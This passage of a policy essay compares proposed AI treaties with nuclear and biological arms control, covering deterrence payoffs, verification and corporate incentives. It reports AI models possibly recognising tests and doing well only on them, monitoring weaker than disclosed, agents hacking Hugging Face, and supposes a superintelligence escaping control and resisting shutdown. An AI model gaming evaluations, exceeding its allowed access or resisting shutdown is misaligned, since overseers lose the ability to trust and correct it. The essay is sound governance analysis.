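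Governments could try to impose the penalty early by sabotaging a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace only while countries could see much of each other's AI work. Projects would need security strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think this arrangement carries a high risk of war and prefer an internationally coordinated halt.

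### When a cautious developer has a reckless rival

Every bomb added fallout, but a superintelligence can wipe out humanity only once, so suppose that building one does 12 units of expected harm to everybody and that a second project adds no more. The private gain and the rival's loss are still 10. A cautious developer, which counts all the harm, then faces these payoffs.

| | The rival abstains | The rival builds |
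|---|---|---|
| The cautious developer abstains | 0 | −22 |
| The cautious developer builds | −2 | −12 |

A cautious developer does best to abstain if its rival abstains and to build if its rival builds. Two cautious developers therefore have no reason to cheat on a ban, but each may fear that the other will. In this example, a developer does better by abstaining only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival is abstaining too. Verification would still help, because it would reassure each developer that the other is abstaining.

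An indifferent rival gains 10 by building, regardless of what others do. A cautious developer that knows this will also build, since building leaves it at −12 rather than −22. One reckless company could therefore draw all the others into a race they would have preferred to avoid.

This conclusion depends on a second project adding no danger. If a second project doubled the harm, the cautious developer would lose 24 by joining the race and 22 by staying out, so it should stay out. Amodei and his critics disagree about roughly this point. He thinks a responsible company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, while Benton thinks competition among such companies makes each one less safe. Neither treaty's history can settle this, because a second country's fallout plainly added to the first country's.

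### Strontium in teeth and judgements about AI

Scientists could measure fallout, even in children's teeth, but they could only roughly estimate how many people it would kill. Governments could still agree on a treaty because both sides accepted that nuclear tests spread radioactive dust around the world.

There is no comparable measurement of the danger that people will lose control of AI. Cotra writes that there is no settled way to find out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

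Companies rely on chains of judgement instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If so, the tests resemble the first foreign visits to Biopreparat, whose managers had time to prepare. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, the company raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". Other laboratories could not check either rating by repeating a measurement, as they could with a dose of strontium.

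In October, METR researchers reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

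Their review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. We can infer little about later models from the reviewers' agreement, because limited ability is the one protection that progress in AI is bound to remove.

More access did not produce a clear measurement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive private data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so other specialists cannot fully check the reasoning. Secrecy caused a similar problem with an American overestimate of Soviet earthquakes in 1959, which went uncorrected for years because the work was classified.

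Accidents can persuade people when measurements are missing. The Castle Bravo test made fallout a worldwide issue in 1954, and the incidents of 2026 led companies to slow some of their training. In one of those incidents, Benton writes, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Castle Bravo exposed the crew of the Lucky Dragon to a large dose of the same radiation that others feared in small doses. A break-in by AI agents shows that a company's controls can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction.

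Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see the same problem in checking military AI. They give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz find no comparable way to detect a harmful AI system before it does harm. Researchers are trying to work out how a model operates from the numbers inside it, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

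This argument applies less to a treaty that limits chips. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use without knowing how dangerous a model is, so they could still catch some violations. But unlike fallout, a chip count doesn't show that a violation is harmful, so the treaty's supporters would have to persuade governments of the danger by other means.

### Could narrower AI replace underground tests?

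Both superpowers found it easier to give up tests in the air because they could keep testing underground. The obvious counterpart is AI that is useful but falls short of outperforming people at nearly everything, such as a system that designs medicines or reads scans. The draft treaties described earlier would allow such work, and people could keep using existing models.

In the model, a good substitute makes an indifferent actor much easier to deter. Suppose narrower AI is worth 8 to each rival. A developer that breaks the ban gets 10 from the forbidden system but loses 8 to its rival's permitted systems, so it gains only 2. If the penalty is 40, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of detection is 20%, a penalty of 8 is enough, compared with 40 without the substitute. With no penalty, cheating still pays, because an actor that ignores the harm has nothing to lose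 by trying.

Whether narrower AI is worth 8 out of 10 depends on what people expect from superintelligence. Narrower AI may satisfy a hospital that wants better diagnoses, but it will not satisfy a government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power. Similarly, a better microscope would not have satisfied the biologists who promised Moscow new weapons.

The boundary between permitted and forbidden AI systems is also less stable than the test ban's boundary between underground and atmospheric tests. Further training can make a narrow model more general, while repeated underground testing never becomes atmospheric testing. Better chips and training methods developed for permitted systems would also make a forbidden project cheaper and easier to hide. Underground testing improved warheads, but it did not make a secret atmospheric test harder to detect.

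The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the test ban on condition that the weapons laboratories kept working and could resume atmospheric tests quickly. AI companies would probably want a similar condition. Permitted work would keep their staff practised and their data centres running, which might win their support but would also leave them ready to resume banned work soon after their government left a treaty. The United States took about eight months to return to atmospheric testing after the moratorium collapsed in 1961. A company whose data centres were already running permitted models might need much less time.

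### Commercial value and private companies

Biological weapons had no commercial market, so no shareholders lost money when Nixon gave them up. Calvin's list of complaints against Anthropic includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, and a company with such commitments needs its models to keep improving. Investors and workers who depend on the company's growth would resist a ban in ways that germ warfare scientists at Fort Detrick could not.

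Commercial value also gives governments a way to enforce a ban. A company has customers to lose, and a court can seize its bank accounts and chips, so it has more at stake than a secret military institute. It must also show a product to sell it, so a company that hid a forbidden model would give up most of the ordinary revenue, though it could still use the model privately, for example for research or financial trading. Similarly, the owner of hidden germ weapons could not openly use them to deter anyone.

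Both treaties were agreements among governments about work that governments controlled. Companies lead AI development, and Fujimoto and Benz suggest that companies may give too little weight to national interests. But a company has no veto in the Security Council. Police can search its offices, and its staff can resign and speak publicly, as Benton did, while employees of Biopreparat worked under KGB surveillance. A government would have much better tools to stop a reckless company at home than the United States had against the Soviet military.

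Those tools are of little use if the government wants the company to succeed. A state that saw an AI company as its best hope against a rival might lie to protect it, as Soviet officials did for Biopreparat. Other countries would then face the old problem of checking whether a government is telling the truth.

### When discovery comes too late

Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was about 18 years after its major expansion. They were lucky that the delay did so little damage. Biological weapons harm nobody until they leak or someone uses them, and Soviet leaders never ordered an attack. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected, diplomats still had years to protest, negotiate and visit laboratories.

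A superintelligence that escaped control would not need anyone's order to cause harm. If it could act quickly and resist being switched off, discovering the project afterwards would not help. Inspectors would then have to find the project before it produced a superintelligence. A verification system that reliably exposed every violation within five years would work for biological weapons but be too slow for AI.

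Even a developer may not know in time what it has built. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this in November, after the company gave it private data. Outsiders judging a secret project would know far less and probably need longer.

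The danger is smaller if AI passes human ability gradually, because other countries might then notice unusual discoveries or weapons and respond while they still could. Paul Christiano's argument about a majority stopping a reckless minority requires this chance to respond. Nobody knows how much warning there would be. The Soviet case shows that governments can suspect a violation for years without acting on it, so early signs would not be enough by themselves.

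### What scholars conclude from the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Many of them point out the same differences. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, and a trained model can spread as a computer file, which has no nuclear parallel. AI progress is fast, private companies lead it, and no event comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger.

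Hatz still finds the comparison useful for the concepts and warnings it can supply, even if no nuclear institution could be copied. The main warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body take control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. France and China made nearly the same objection to the test ban, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the Baruch Plan.

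Another study in the review bears on Amodei's case for staying at the frontier. Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also found that the race is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. A responsible company that catches up with the leader could therefore make the race more dangerous, unless its example changes how the others behave.

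Hatz's method probably favours the analogy. The review left out works that made no recommendations for AI, so it would probably have excluded a paper concluding that nuclear history holds no lessons. The defence of the analogy is also hard to refute, because both similarities and differences count as lessons. This approach is reasonable for finding ideas, but it cannot show that a particular treaty would work.

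People disagree more sharply about the Biological Weapons Convention. Advocates of an AI treaty sometimes cite it as proof that hostile powers can cooperate. Critics reply that the Soviet Union was expanding its programme when it signed, and that Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty". Some advocates accept this and say an AI agreement would therefore need inspectors. The convention shows that rivals can agree on a rule in a hostile period and that most governments will follow it. Such compliance is valuable when each additional violator adds to the danger, but it offers much less protection if a single violator could endanger everyone.

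Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control for AI and recommend measures that build confidence by making governments' work more transparent. The convention's voluntary declarations had the same purpose, but they did not expose the Soviet programme.
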